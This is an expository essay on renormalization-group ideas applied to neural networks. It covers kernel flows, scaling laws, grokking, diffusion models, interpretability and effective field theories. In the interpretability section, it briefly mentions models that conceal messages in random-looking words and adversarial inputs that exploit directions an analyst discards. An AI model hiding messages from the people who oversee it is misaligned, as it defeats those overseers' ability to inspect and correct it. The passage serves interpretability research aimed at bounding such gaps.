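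Whether infinitely wide networks learn representations depends on how their weights scale with width. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a forum essay, explains that in the usual scaling, each weight in a network of width n moves by order 1/√n during training, which is too little to change the kernel. In the mean-field scaling, weights move by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the network learns features even in the infinite limit. The essay traces a line from early studies of signals in random networks to maximal-update parameterization, a rule for carrying settings such as the learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one. It describes this rule as perhaps the clearest practical application of modern deep learning theory, but argues that a theory of which features a network learns is still far off.

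*Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary, 2022) proposes two alternatives to depth as the scale in a random network: the resolution of the input data and the spread of the random weights, σ_W. The kernel of the paper's one-layer network falls with the distance between inputs as exp(−σ_W²|x−y|²/2d), where d is the number of input components. Apart from an overall factor, doubling σ_W has the same effect as doubling every distance between inputs. This helps explain the paper's main result, that networks with different σ_W lie on one RG trajectory. The numerical checks are preliminary, and the paper does not consider training.

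Lee, Lee and Yi (2024), in *Dynamic neuron approach to deep neural networks*, include training by treating the training error as an energy. They turn the neurons' values into extra variables and add a penalty that keeps each layer's values close to those computed from the previous layer. The energy then couples only neighbouring layers, as in the Ising chain, and an RG step removes layers. They work through a case with one neuron per layer and a single training example, and acknowledge that it could be far from real networks.

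### Unlearned detail as noise

A different notion of scale appears once a network has data to learn from. A very wide network in the usual scaling makes the same predictions as Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits data with a fixed kernel. One can break any function of the input into the kernel's eigenfunctions, or modes. Each mode is a pattern over the data, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much random networks vary along that pattern. In the simplest approximation, training reproduces each mode of the target function up to a fraction

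λ/(λ + σ²/η),

where η is the average number of training examples and σ² is the ridge parameter, the variance of the noise that the method assumes in the labels. With σ² = 1 and η = 100, the network learns 91 per cent of a mode with λ = 0.1 and 9 per cent of a mode with λ = 0.001.

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, use the eigenvalue as the scale. They remove the unlearnable modes from the description, starting with the smallest eigenvalues and working up in thin shells. These modes cannot simply be dropped, because a finite sample mixes them with the others. If the values of the modes over the data behave like independent bell curves, however, the effect of removing a shell is very simple:

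new σ² = old σ² + the sum of the removed eigenvalues.

Variation too fine for the network to learn acts like additional noise in the labels. The flow stops at the first learnable mode, where λ equals the current σ² divided by η. A larger data set therefore stops the coarse-graining earlier and leaves more modes in the description.

Only the total of the removed eigenvalues affects the result. Two networks whose kernels agree on the learnable modes and have the same total for the rest make the same average predictions of the learnable part, even if they treat the fine detail differently. This insensitivity to detail depends on the bell-curve assumption. When Howard, Jefferson and colleagues relax the assumption slightly, the ridge parameter comes to depend on the input, so the network tolerates larger errors on some inputs than on others.

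The formula for the ridge was largely known. Earlier theorists had found, without using RG, that averaging over data sets raises the ridge parameter by the contribution of unlearnable modes. The new calculation reinterprets their result as an RG flow and adds a sharp cutoff.

Renormalization also yields learning curves. The error of many real networks falls as a power of the number of training examples, η, a regularity known as a neural scaling law. Kernel eigenvalues of real data sets often follow a power law too, λ ∝ k^(−(1+α)), where k ranks the modes from the largest eigenvalue down. If the target follows the same law and the noise is fixed, the error falls as η^(−α/(1+α)). Without label noise, the ridge comes entirely from the removed modes, the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to η, and the error falls as η^(−α). For α = 0.5, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor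 of 2.2 with noise and 3.2 without.

The noiseless exponent agrees with one that earlier theorists derived by solving self-consistent equations, so this check compares two calculations. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues call the derivation heuristic because the effective ridge is about as large as the error, which is the limit of the approximation's valid range.

### Power-law data and scaling intervals

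The flow of the ridge parameter leaves out half of an RG step. It removes variables but never rescales the rest, so it cannot say which couplings grow and which shrink. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the rescaling. They study wide networks trained by gradient descent with added noise of strength κ, which plays the part of the ridge. After long training on P examples, the network's output f has a Boltzmann distribution with the energy

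½ Σ [f_k²/λ_k + (P/κ)(f_k − y_k)²], summed over the modes k,

where y_k is the target's component along mode k. The first term penalises outputs that a random network would rarely produce, and the second penalises errors. The eigenvalues follow λ_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), and the target follows y_k² ∝ k^(−(1+β)), so a small β means that much of the target lies in fine modes. The network learns modes up to about k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). (One sentence in the paper swaps the learnable and unlearnable cases, but its formulas agree with the version here.)

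An RG step removes the modes with k above 1/ℓ of its highest value, then multiplies the remaining labels k by ℓ to restore the original range. A power law keeps its form under this change, and P/κ grows by a factor ℓ^(1+α), so it is relevant. For α = 1, P/κ grows fourfold with each doubling of scale, as the φ² coupling does in the Gaussian field, and 1/λ_k corresponds to the gradient term.

The analysis becomes harder when the modes interact. Real networks depart from the Gaussian process because they have finite width or a loss that is not a simple square, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent these effects with an extra term of strength U that is quartic in the errors. In an ordinary magnet, every site obeys the same law. Because of this symmetry, called translation invariance, waves interact only if their wave numbers add up correctly. A network's inputs have no such symmetry, so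 the quartic term couples every pair of modes to every other pair.

The spectrum is also discrete. The modes are labeled by whole numbers, and rescaling leaves the spacing between labels at one. In a large magnet, by contrast, the allowed wavelengths are so close together that their spacing does not matter. Peraza Coppola and colleagues obtain a continuous theory by filling the gaps between labels with additional modes. Each original mode becomes a band of width one, and rescaling stretches everything else but not the width of these bands.

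As a result, the interaction has no single scaling exponent. When it acts on a mode through the average errors of the other modes, its strength scales as ℓ^(2β). When it acts through their random fluctuations, its strength scales as ℓ^(2β − 1), because the fluctuations of different modes are independent. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval, here from 2β − 1 to 2β. An interaction is strictly relevant if its interval is entirely positive and strictly irrelevant if it is entirely negative. In the case they treat most fully, β = 1 + α, the interval runs from 1 + 2α to 2 + 2α, so the interaction is always relevant.

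Their numerical tests use other values, α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, for which the lower end of the formula is −0.4. The interaction is still relevant, because the fluctuations themselves grow as ℓ^0.9 in this case, and the two factors together give growth as ℓ^0.5.

Because the interaction is relevant, it grows towards the coarse modes and is weakest among the fine ones. More data pushes the boundary k_P between learnable and unlearnable modes towards finer modes, so the flow stops before the interaction has grown much. Networks that differ in U at small P therefore become more alike as P increases, and all of them approach the Gaussian process. This form of universality is unusual, since in magnets microscopic differences fade at larger scales rather than finer ones. The force between quarks weakens at short distances in the same way, which particle physicists call asymptotic freedom.

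### How far the theory matches experiment

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the theory with simulated training runs of 50 million steps at U = 0.05. They compared the average error remaining in each mode with three predictions. The RG prediction was closer than both the Gaussian process prediction without U and a standard first-order correction for U. The remaining gap was largest at intermediate modes, near the boundary of learnability, where they had expected their approximation to be worst.

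A further experiment tested whether a network with half the data can behave like one with all of it. The larger system had 1,000 training examples and κ ≈ 3.98, which puts the boundary of learnability at about the hundredth mode. A system with 500 examples and the same settings had larger errors. When κ and U were recalculated with the flow equations to put the smaller system on the same RG trajectory, its errors matched those of the larger system for all 500 modes that the two had in common.

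Much of this success does not depend on the interaction. If U is zero, the recipe is to keep P/κ constant, so half as many examples need half as much noise. A nonzero U only adds a correction. Peraza Coppola and colleagues describe the test as artificial and note that it relied on heavy regularization, meaning strong noise. They suggest that a similar calculation could guide the choice of settings when a network's width increases, but leave this to future work.

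The theory also predicts how the interaction changes the scaling law. The table gives the exponents for α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, and splits the error into a systematic part and a part from random fluctuations.

| Part of the error | Gaussian process | Slowest-fading correction from U |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | P^(−0.25) | P^(−0.42) |
| Fluctuations | P^(−0.17) | P^(−0.33) |

The corrections shrink faster than the terms they correct, as the argument about universality requires, but only slightly. For the fluctuations, the relative size of the correction falls as P^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues likewise conclude, in general terms, that the deviations from the Gaussian process may be significant at any realistic data size.

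To check the scaling law, they compared a numerical solution of the flow equations with a closed formula, and the two agreed above about a million examples. This comparison tests the algebra, not the behaviour of trained networks. Their approximation gives identical training and test errors, so it cannot describe overfitting. They have not yet compared the predicted exponents with the scaling laws of practical networks.

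### Data as the scale

*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) defines scale using the Fisher information, which measures how easily data can distinguish two nearby settings of a model's parameters, rather than using space, layers or kernels. For a coin, 100 tosses determine the probability of heads to within about 0.05, and 10,000 tosses to within about 0.005. Coins with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 are therefore distinct models at 10,000 tosses but practically the same at 100. A limit on the number of possible measurements plays the role of the shortest length, and lowering that limit merges models that the remaining data cannot distinguish. Parameters are relevant if a few measurements can determine them and irrelevant if that would take many.

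An earlier paper, *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (2022), supplies the mathematics. Learning from data sharpens a probability distribution over models. Reversing this process blurs the distribution as diffusion would, and the paper describes a correspondence between this blurring and an exact form of RG.

The definition applies to any statistical model, so it avoids the obstacles that discrete spectra and missing symmetries create, but it has produced fewer tested numerical results. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues point out that a flow of this kind discards data, so the quantities it leaves unchanged are those that the data constrained least. They judge that no earlier RG approach had predicted analytically how well networks perform on new data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add that this approach has no rescaling step.

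### Grokking and a map from 500 neurons to 250

The most literal attempt to coarse-grain a trained network concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can answer new ones correctly. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. All 30 main runs reached 99 per cent test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, which they treat as the critical point. They treat the epoch as analogous to temperature, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as analogous to a magnetic field.

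Hidden neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues assigned them some. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts in the training loss, then arranged the neurons on a line so that strongly coupled ones sit close together. They merged neighbours in pairs, leaving 250 blocks, and added up the couplings between blocks. They summarised the couplings before and after this step by the average strength between nearest neighbours and the average strength between next-nearest neighbours, and fitted a linear map from the old averages to the new ones. The map stretches differences by a factor of 1.57 in one direction and −1.62 in another. They used standard formulas to calculate five critical exponents from these two factors, and compared the exponents with direct measurements.

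| What the exponent describes | Measured directly | From the fitted map | If both factors were 1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the training loss | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.512 |
| Size of the weights | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| Variance of the size of the weights | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| Sharpening as the modulus grows | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.488 |
| Response to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.048 |

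The map's exponents differ from the measured ones by 1 to 10 per cent. The two factors are almost equal, however, and replacing both with their geometric mean (last column) gives differences of 2 to 12 per cent. A single number accounts for nearly all the agreement, which is therefore weaker support for the map than it first appears.

That number is based on little data. The fit uses 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but weights them so heavily towards the centre that five of them account for 97 per cent of the weight. The effective sample is about 2.3 combinations, while each row of the map has three fitted numbers. The two average couplings also vary almost in step, giving the fit a condition number of 208. Small errors in the measured couplings can therefore become large errors in the map. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative sign of one factor to the structure of their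 two-number summary, not to physical alternation.

The procedure also differs from RG in ways that better statistics would not fix. An RG step sums over the variables it removes, whereas this one sets the differences within each pair of neurons to zero. Critical exponents are defined at a fixed point, where merging leaves the couplings unchanged, but the fit includes a free constant and so does not require this of the couplings at epoch 145. Irrelevant directions explain universality in magnets, but this map has none, because both of its directions grow. The chain is barely one-dimensional, since the nearest pairs of neurons couple only 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest.

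The direct measurements also have weaknesses. The first three rows of the table come from separate fits, each over only about a threefold range of distance from the critical epoch. The variance of the weights' size, which should peak at a critical point, peaks at epoch 118.

Stronger evidence for scaling comes from varying the modulus. In 350 further runs with seven moduli, the test accuracy curves lined up after rescaling with an exponent of 1.444. The best-fitting exponent was 1.50 or 1.39, depending on which quantity Chen and colleagues compared. The transition thus appears to sharpen regularly with task size. But this result does not involve merging neurons, and the fitted map tracks two average couplings, so it does not establish whether a network of 250 merged neurons could still add.

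### A fixed kernel and a learned one

Most of these results are about how networks train, not what they represent. The flow of kernels through depth determines which random starting weights let a signal pass through many layers. The flow of the ridge parameter and the scaling intervals determine how quickly errors fall as data accumulate. In the kernel calculations, the architecture and the distribution of inputs fix the modes and their order before training uses any labels. A network described by these calculations can learn to tell cats from dogs if that distinction lies in learnable modes, but it forms no new intermediate variables, and it learns the modes in the same order for every task.

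The closest thing to an abstraction in this setting is the set of learnable modes, together with one number that accounts for everything finer. As in an effective field theory, unresolved detail appears only as a change in a parameter. However, the kernel determines which modes count as fine, and the modes along which a random network varies most may not be the ones that matter to a person or a task.

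Training must change the kernel to produce abstractions of the kind seen in image classifiers. The first correction in Roberts and Yaida's theory describes the start of this change. The quartic term of Peraza Coppola and colleagues can represent some of its effects, but in their model those effects fade as the amount of data grows. They regard departures from the Gaussian process as crucial to the success of modern networks. Their theory implies that the fading should stop if β is negative, meaning that the target lies mostly in modes the kernel ranks as fine, because the Gaussian fixed point is then unstable. This agrees with separate work on two-layer linear networks, in which learning features changed the speed of learning for such targets. A concept like "cat" would be such a target if an untrained network's kernel spreads it over fine modes, and a theory of how the network comes to represent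 it would have to describe how the kernel changes.

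## What plays the part of scale in images and text

RG requires an ordering from fine to coarse and a way to tell which variables are near each other. In a magnet, distance provides both. The kernel theories replaced distance with the size of an eigenvalue. Most modern networks learn from images and text. Images have a natural length scale, and physicists have turned one way of generating them into an RG flow in a fairly strict sense. Researchers have not yet settled what the scale is for text.

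### Noise that erases fine detail first

The pixels of a photograph lie on a grid, so distance has its usual meaning. A photograph is also a sum of waves, and long waves vary far more from one photograph to the next than short ones. Masuki and Ashida (2026), in *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling*, note that the variance of a wave falls roughly as 1/k², where k is proportional to the number of cycles across the picture. Under this rule, a wave with 2 cycles has about 1,000 times the variance of a wave with 64. The Gaussian field of the first section has the same 1/k² spectrum when only its gradient coupling y₁ is present.

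To train a diffusion model, a program adds growing amounts of independent random noise to every pixel of a photograph until only noise remains. The noise has the same variance at every wavelength, so it hides the short waves first, because they are the weakest in photographs. The network learns to remove a little noise at each level. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so the overall composition settles before the textures and edges. Greenspan and colleagues treat the noise level as the scale and suggest that the relevant features are those that stay predictive across many noise levels.

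The ordering comes from the photographs, not the noise. If every wave had the same variance, the noise would obscure them all at the same time.

### Blurring as an RG flow

Cotler and Rezchikov (2023), in *Renormalizing Diffusion Models*, do not count ordinary diffusion models as RG, because each pixel evolves independently of its neighbours. They start from the physics instead and show that essentially all reasonable RG schemes for continuous fields can be written as random processes. In their main example, every pixel drifts towards the average of its neighbours and also receives a little noise:

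dφ = ∇²φ dt + noise.

After a time t, this process has multiplied the amplitude of the original wave with wavenumber k by e^(−k²t) and added noise. When a wave has lost 10 per cent of its amplitude, waves with two, four and eight times its wavenumber retain 66, 19 and 0.1 per cent of theirs. The accumulated noise has a variance proportional to 1/k², so the process ends in the Gaussian field with only a gradient term.

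This process separates scales much more sharply than ordinary noise does. The table gives the ratio of signal variance to noise variance at the moment when the two are equal for a wave with 16 cycles. It assumes photographs whose 1/k² spectrum matches the end state.

| Cycles across the picture | Independent noise on each pixel | Blurring with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 23 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.3 |
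| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.000015 |

This is RG in a precise sense, because the distribution of pictures at time t has its own Hamiltonian, whose couplings change with t, and new kinds of interaction appear, as they do in a block-spin calculation. A network can reverse the process if it has learned the score, the direction in which the logarithm of a picture's probability rises fastest. A diffusion model trained on the blurring process learns this score at every t and so learns an inverse RG flow. *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows* (2025) derives a similar model from Polchinski's equation, a standard exact form of RG. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Cotler and Rezchikov showed in separate work that Polchinski's flow is a steepest descent of the KL divergence from a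 Gaussian reference, if one measures the length of a step by how much probability it moves and how far.

A coarse-graining step has no inverse, because many sharp faces blur into the same image. The network reverses the flow of the distribution without recovering the original picture. It draws one of the possible sharp faces with the right probability, and the detail it adds comes from the training examples.

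Cotler and Rezchikov also emphasise rescaling, the half of an RG step that image models leave out. Blurring alone makes most distributions Gaussian, but a flow that also rescales the field can have strongly non-Gaussian fixed points. In their experiments, they learned the flows of simple field theories, not of photographs. Developers of image generators had already adopted the same blurring process for practical reasons. This is good evidence that generating coarse structure first helps, but weaker evidence that the rest of RG, with its fixed points and scaling dimensions, is useful for images.

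The parallel has two further limits. First, the flow runs over the noise level, which the model's designer chooses, not over the network's layers, so even a perfect inverse RG flow leaves open whether the layers build abstractions. Second, "coarse" here means only "long-wavelength". Two breeds of dog, for example, may differ mainly in coat texture, which blurring removes early.

### Modelling the detail given the coarse picture

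Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group*, keep closer to the physicist's practice of tracking couplings. They split a picture into a coarse version with half as many pixels per side and three wavelet fields, which record the lost detail in different orientations. A 64 × 64 picture becomes 1,024 coarse values and 3,072 values of detail, from which one can rebuild it exactly. The same split then applies to the coarse version, and so on. The probability of the full picture is, up to a constant, the probability of the coarsest version multiplied by one factor per scale:

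P(detail at this scale | the coarser picture).

Each factor has its own energy function with a modest number of couplings, which Marchand and colleagues fit to examples by minimising a KL divergence. To generate an image, the program samples the coarsest version, then the detail given that version, and repeats this at finer scales down to single pixels.

Near a phase transition, distant parts of a field are correlated, so a simulation that changes the field locally takes very long to produce an independent sample. This factorisation avoids the problem because the detail has only short-range correlations even then, so it can be sampled quickly. Marchand and colleagues tested the method on a Gaussian field, on a standard model of magnets and on simulated maps of gravitational lensing by dark matter, which involve long-range forces. The method also represents fixed points explicitly, as conditional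 couplings that repeat from one scale to the next.

### Local rules for a whole face

If each scale needs only short-range rules, a network that processes small patches should be able to build a large picture. Masuki and Ashida proved a theorem based on this idea and tested it in an experiment. Their method is closely related to diffusion and uses Polchinski's flow. Once the short waves are pure noise, they contain no information about the picture, so the program drops them and stores the rest on a smaller grid. A patch of fixed size then covers more of the picture. In the reverse process, the program draws new random short waves and adds them.

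The theorem states that local rules can reproduce the whole distribution to any chosen accuracy with a patch that widens only as the logarithm of the picture's width. It rests on strong assumptions. One is that the interactions at each stage of the flow reach little further than the current blurring length, which physicists have established only for certain field theories. Another is that, when the data have a hidden global property such as the pose of a face, a patch reveals nearly everything that the rest of the picture could reveal about that property.

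The Ising chain meets the main requirement, because its interactions are strictly local. Masuki and Ashida gave a network a window of 25 sites on a chain of 1,024, and it reproduced correlation lengths of up to 256 sites. The coarsest grid had 16 sites, so the window covered the entire chain. A network with the same window and ordinary noise failed at long distances.

Photographs of faces were a harder test. At 64 × 64 pixels the RG-based method produced more coherent faces than ordinary noise did, even when the window covered the whole picture, so part of the benefit comes from working scale by scale. At 256 × 256 pixels its faces were still better, but the two eyes could differ in shape or orientation. Masuki and Ashida suspect that a patch at this resolution contains too little information about identity, pose or lighting. The model for the larger faces was also trained on only 5,000 photographs,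 which may have contributed.

If their explanation is right, the missing variables are the abstract ones. Given a person's identity, each part of a face may follow local rules, but identity is not a blurred version of the picture. Masuki and Ashida propose supplying such information through a separate model. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* describes wavelet models that capture faces with neighbourhoods of fixed size, but similarly rely on a global model for the coarsest version.

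### Candidate scales for text

Text is a sequence of words, so one could use distance along the sequence as length and the amount of surrounding text as the scale. Blocks of neighbouring words would then correspond to blocks of spins. But words such as "dog" and "bites" can't be combined by majority rule as spins can, and the words that interact are often not neighbours. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", five words back, and not with "cabinet" beside it.

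Another candidate for scale is how long a variable persists. Greenspan and colleagues point out that language models track setting, speaker, topic and emotional tone, which stay stable over long stretches of text, as well as grammar and the meanings of individual words, which change quickly. Persistence resembles a correlation length and fits the intuition that topic is coarser than syntax. However, it is a poor guide to importance, since a single "not" can reverse the conclusion of a long document.

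Kernel spectra provide an ordering that does not depend on position. For text or any other data, one can rank patterns over the data by eigenvalue and drop those with the smallest eigenvalues. The blog essay *Fruit of Preterition* adds that each pattern is paired with a pattern over the network's weights. A coarse variable made from a group of patterns would therefore identify both the inputs it concerns and the weights that produce it.

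These orderings need not agree. A diffusion model is trained on explicit noise levels, whereas a language model is trained to predict text without being given a scale. Greenspan and colleagues expect that any single natural scale would combine several candidates, and they count relating these candidates among the core open problems.

### Distance, units and fixed points

Whichever ordering one chooses, coarse-graining also requires a notion of nearness. Language models combine words through attention, which lets each word draw directly on any earlier word, with weights that depend on the content. RG can handle long-range forces, as in the magnet whose interaction falls as 1/r³, but the strength of those forces varies regularly with distance, and attention weights need not.

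Greenspan and colleagues list other possible meanings of "near", such as closeness in a graph of language or similarity measured by a kernel. They warn that a bad choice would produce cryptic descriptions in which everything interacts with everything. Locality depends on the choice of variables even in physics. The critical Ising model has an equivalent description in terms of particles called fermions, and a smoothing step that is local for the fermions is non-local for the spins.

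Rescaling is a separate difficulty. In the Gaussian field, counting powers of length gave the exponents that made one coupling grow and another shrink. The numbers inside a network have no units to count, and Greenspan and colleagues write that the principles for rescaling them are currently unknown. Peraza Coppola and colleagues avoided this problem in their kernel theory by assuming power-law spectra, which keep their form when one relabels the modes. Greenspan and colleagues likewise recommend looking for quantities in networks that follow power laws.

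Without a rescaling rule, nobody can say whether a coupling grows or shrinks, so "relevant" loses its RG meaning and just means "useful". There may also be no fixed points. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason for the space of network descriptions to contain them, and expect that endless coarse-graining would leave only meaningless noise. They would stop the flow at the scale where someone measures a behaviour of interest.

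### The proposal for scale-aware interpretability

A February 2026 paper by Greenspan and colleagues sets out a research programme for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, but reports no experiments. It builds on their distinction between implicit renormalization, which the model performs, and explicit renormalization, which an analyst performs. The implicit cutoff is the finest structure that a model with finite resources has learned, and a sharp drop in a kernel's eigenvalues may indicate where it lies. The explicit cutoff is the resolution of the analyst's tool. The analyst should not claim to resolve anything finer than the model does.

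The analyst would begin with a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and at least one observable, such as task performance or a measure of unsafe behaviour. Each observable has an error budget, the amount it may change when detail is removed. The procedure should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it dropped. The hope is that, given the coarse description, perturbations confined to the discarded part "cannot change observable X more than ε".

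Such a bound would matter for safety because harmful behaviour might depend on details that an analyst ignores. Greenspan and colleagues mention models that conceal messages in words that look random, and maps of cause and effect inside a network that fail when the inputs change slightly. Existing tools are designed to reconstruct a network's internal values accurately or to be readable, and give no guarantee about what they miss.

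Small variation in the data does not guarantee that a direction can be safely discarded. Suppose an observable depends linearly on the values in one layer, and the part of its weight vector in the discarded directions has length 0.01. A perturbation of size 10 in those directions can then change the observable by at most 0.1. If the observable is 50 layers later, and each layer can amplify a disturbance by a factor of 1.2, this limit rises about 9,000-fold. A direction that hardly varies in ordinary use may therefore still matter if an adversary finds an input that activates it.

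Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable but would prefer a strict one. They note that in physics, the separation of scales that would justify such a bound comes from schemes that preserve locality. To test a bound in networks, they propose perturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring the observables. This can refute a claimed bound, but no number of trials can establish the worst case. They also warn of dangerously irrelevant features, a term from physics for quantities that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour.

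### When a "scientist" feature splits

Greenspan and colleagues' example of explicit renormalization is the sparse autoencoder, a widely used interpretability tool. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, in a network's internal values and reconstructs each set of values from a few of them. Many features match recognisable concepts. In a small dictionary, one feature may respond to scientists in general, and in a larger dictionary it splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The researchers compare this with RG flows, in which quantities that look identical at a coarse scale separate at a finer one.

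The comparison is suggestive, but it lacks RG's rule linking one scale to the next, by which the fine description determines the coarse one. An analyst normally trains the small and large dictionaries separately, so the "scientist" feature need not summarize the individual scientists. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that separate training runs can produce different features. They also cite absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one that should also apply, so a "scientist" feature might not activate for Einstein.

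Matryoshka autoencoders address part of the problem by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring each to reconstruct the values by itself. This ties the levels together, but the analyst still picks their sizes. Greenspan and colleagues class dictionary size with width and learning rate as a setting that influences which scales appear, not as the scale they are looking for.

They hope to repeat the history of the sparse autoencoder, which grew out of a toy model of how networks store more features than they have neurons. They would first train a toy model of renormalization on data with a known hierarchy, then develop a general tool from it. The follow-up work they list from 2026 includes code for generating such data and a candidate scale based on how text is divided into tokens, the word fragments that language models read. They also announce autoencoders for learning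 hierarchical features.

### Disagreement about which end is coarse

Sceptics raised several objections to an earlier outline of the programme in 2025. One was that RG does not help anyone recover a fine-scale system from its coarse laws, because many different systems share the same laws. The programme's proponents replied that they want to chart how descriptions at different scales relate, not to reverse RG. They accepted that a network, like a material, can be coarse-grained in many ways, but did not see this as an obstacle.

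In physics, different coarse-graining schemes often lead to the same large-scale theory because they share a fixed point. If networks have no fixed points, two reasonable schemes could disagree, and there would be no basis for choosing between them. The choice of scheme matters even in magnets, where decimation works well on a chain and badly on a square lattice.

Sceptics also argued that a large network probably goes through many phase transitions in training, so no single one would mark the change from harmless to harmful, and that many important changes might not be transitions at all. Proponents answered that particular transitions, such as the one from memorising examples to generalising, are still worth classifying. Another objection was that attention mixes scales by design, and proponents replied that long-range dependence only changes the kind of RG required. That is true of physical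 forces with a known dependence on distance, but for attention someone would first have to find the right measure of distance.

The most basic disagreement was about the direction of the flow. The outline described training as a flow from a coarse description of the data to a finer one, since the network gains structure as it learns. A reader objected that a network compresses detailed inputs into simple labels and generalises by discarding noise, so the flow should run from fine to coarse. The online essay *Renormalization Redux* uses the fine-to-coarse direction for depth, with curve detectors coarse-graining into cat detectors. The reply was that the direction depends on the process, since training adds structure and a trained network discards it, although the later layers can also be seen as refining their features.

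Both descriptions are reasonable, but the freedom to choose between them weakens the analogy as an explanation. The magnet experiments could test the direction of the flow, and they found that RBM flows moved towards the critical temperature, whereas RG moves away from it. Proponents of a theory of language models could run a similar test only if they fixed the scale and the direction of the flow before looking at the network.

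## When large-scale laws do not depend on small-scale detail

Greenspan and colleagues want to bound how much the detail that an analyst leaves out can change a network's behaviour. Physicists do something similar with effective field theories (EFTs), which absorb finer physics into a few parameters and let physicists estimate the resulting error. Manohar (2018) notes in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* that engineers design bridges without knowing about quantum gravity or the forces inside atomic nuclei. They need quantities such as the elastic modulus of steel, which they can measure on the scale of metres.

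### A finite list of numbers

An EFT expands each prediction in powers of a small number δ, usually the ratio of a short distance to a long one. A calculation that stops at order n has an error of order δ^(n+1) and needs only a finite number of parameters. Going to a higher order reduces the error but requires more parameters. Manohar contrasts this with a simple quark model that predicts the properties of particles such as the proton to within about 25 per cent. Physicists have no systematic way to improve that model because it is not the first term of any expansion.

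The hydrogen atom shows how more precise predictions need more parameters. A first calculation of the energy levels requires only one property of the proton, its charge. Corrections of about one part in 1,800 also need the proton's mass, and calculating the tiny splitting behind hydrogen's 21-centimetre radio line needs its magnetic moment. Even more precise calculations need the radius over which the proton's charge extends. The quarks inside the proton affect the atom only through such numbers, which experimenters can measure without looking inside the proton.

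In an effective field theory (EFT), large-scale behaviour at a given accuracy depends on the small-scale theory only through a finite list of numbers. Small-scale details may still strongly affect these numbers, and the list gets longer as the required accuracy rises.

Sometimes the form of a law depends on almost no microscopic detail. Visible light has a wavelength thousands of times the size of an atom, so it cannot resolve the electrons and the nucleus. Because the atom is neutral, the leading interaction involves only the squares of the electric and magnetic fields, and the amount of scattering is proportional to a⁶ω⁴, where a is the atom's size and ω is the light's frequency. Doubling the frequency makes any neutral atom scatter 16 times as much light, which is why the sky is blue. The kind of atom affects the overall amount of scattering, but the amount is always proportional to the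 fourth power of the frequency.

### Power counting for muon decay

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays after about 2.2 microseconds into an electron and two neutrinos. In the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, a particle called the W boson carries the weak force that causes this decay. The W has a mass of 80.4 GeV and the muon a mass of 0.106 GeV. (A gigaelectronvolt, or GeV, is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.) The muon has far too little energy to produce a free W, which enters the calculation only through the factor

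1/(p² − M²) = −(1/M²) [1 + p²/M² + p⁴/M⁴ + …],

where M is the mass of the W and p is the momentum it carries, at most about the muon's mass. Keeping only the first term removes the W from the theory. Four particles then interact at a single point, with a strength G_F that is proportional to g²/M², where g is the W's coupling. Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of this kind in 1933, fifty years before experimenters found the W. It gives a decay rate of G_F² m⁵/(192π³) for a muon of mass m.

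The first neglected term has a relative size of (0.106/80.4)², or about two parts per million. Ferroglia, Greub and colleagues (2013), in *Contributions of the W-boson propagator to muon and tau leptonic decay rates*, calculated that it changes the decay rate by three-fifths of that ratio, or 1.04 parts per million. The error on the measured muon lifetime was then 1.00 parts per million, so experiments had only just become accurate enough for this term to matter. The tau is 17 times as heavy as the muon, and its correction is about 290 parts per million, but the error on its measured lifetime was more than ten times that.

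Power counting is the general rule behind these estimates. Each interaction has a scaling dimension D. In four-dimensional spacetime, it contributes in proportion to (p/Λ)^(D−4) at energy p, where Λ is the energy at which the EFT stops being valid. Equivalently, its coupling is multiplied by 2^(4−D) when the length scale doubles. Fermi's interaction has D = 6 and the leading correction from the W has D = 8, so the correction shrinks fourfold relative to Fermi's term at every doubling. The masses of the W and the muon are 9.6 doublings apart, which gives the same two parts in a million.

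The same counting applies to the proton, which would decay if the forces were unified at very high energy. Manohar estimates that unification at 10¹⁵ GeV would give the proton a lifetime of about 10³⁰ years if the responsible interaction had dimension six. If it had dimension five, the lifetime would be about a year, which the existence of ordinary matter rules out.

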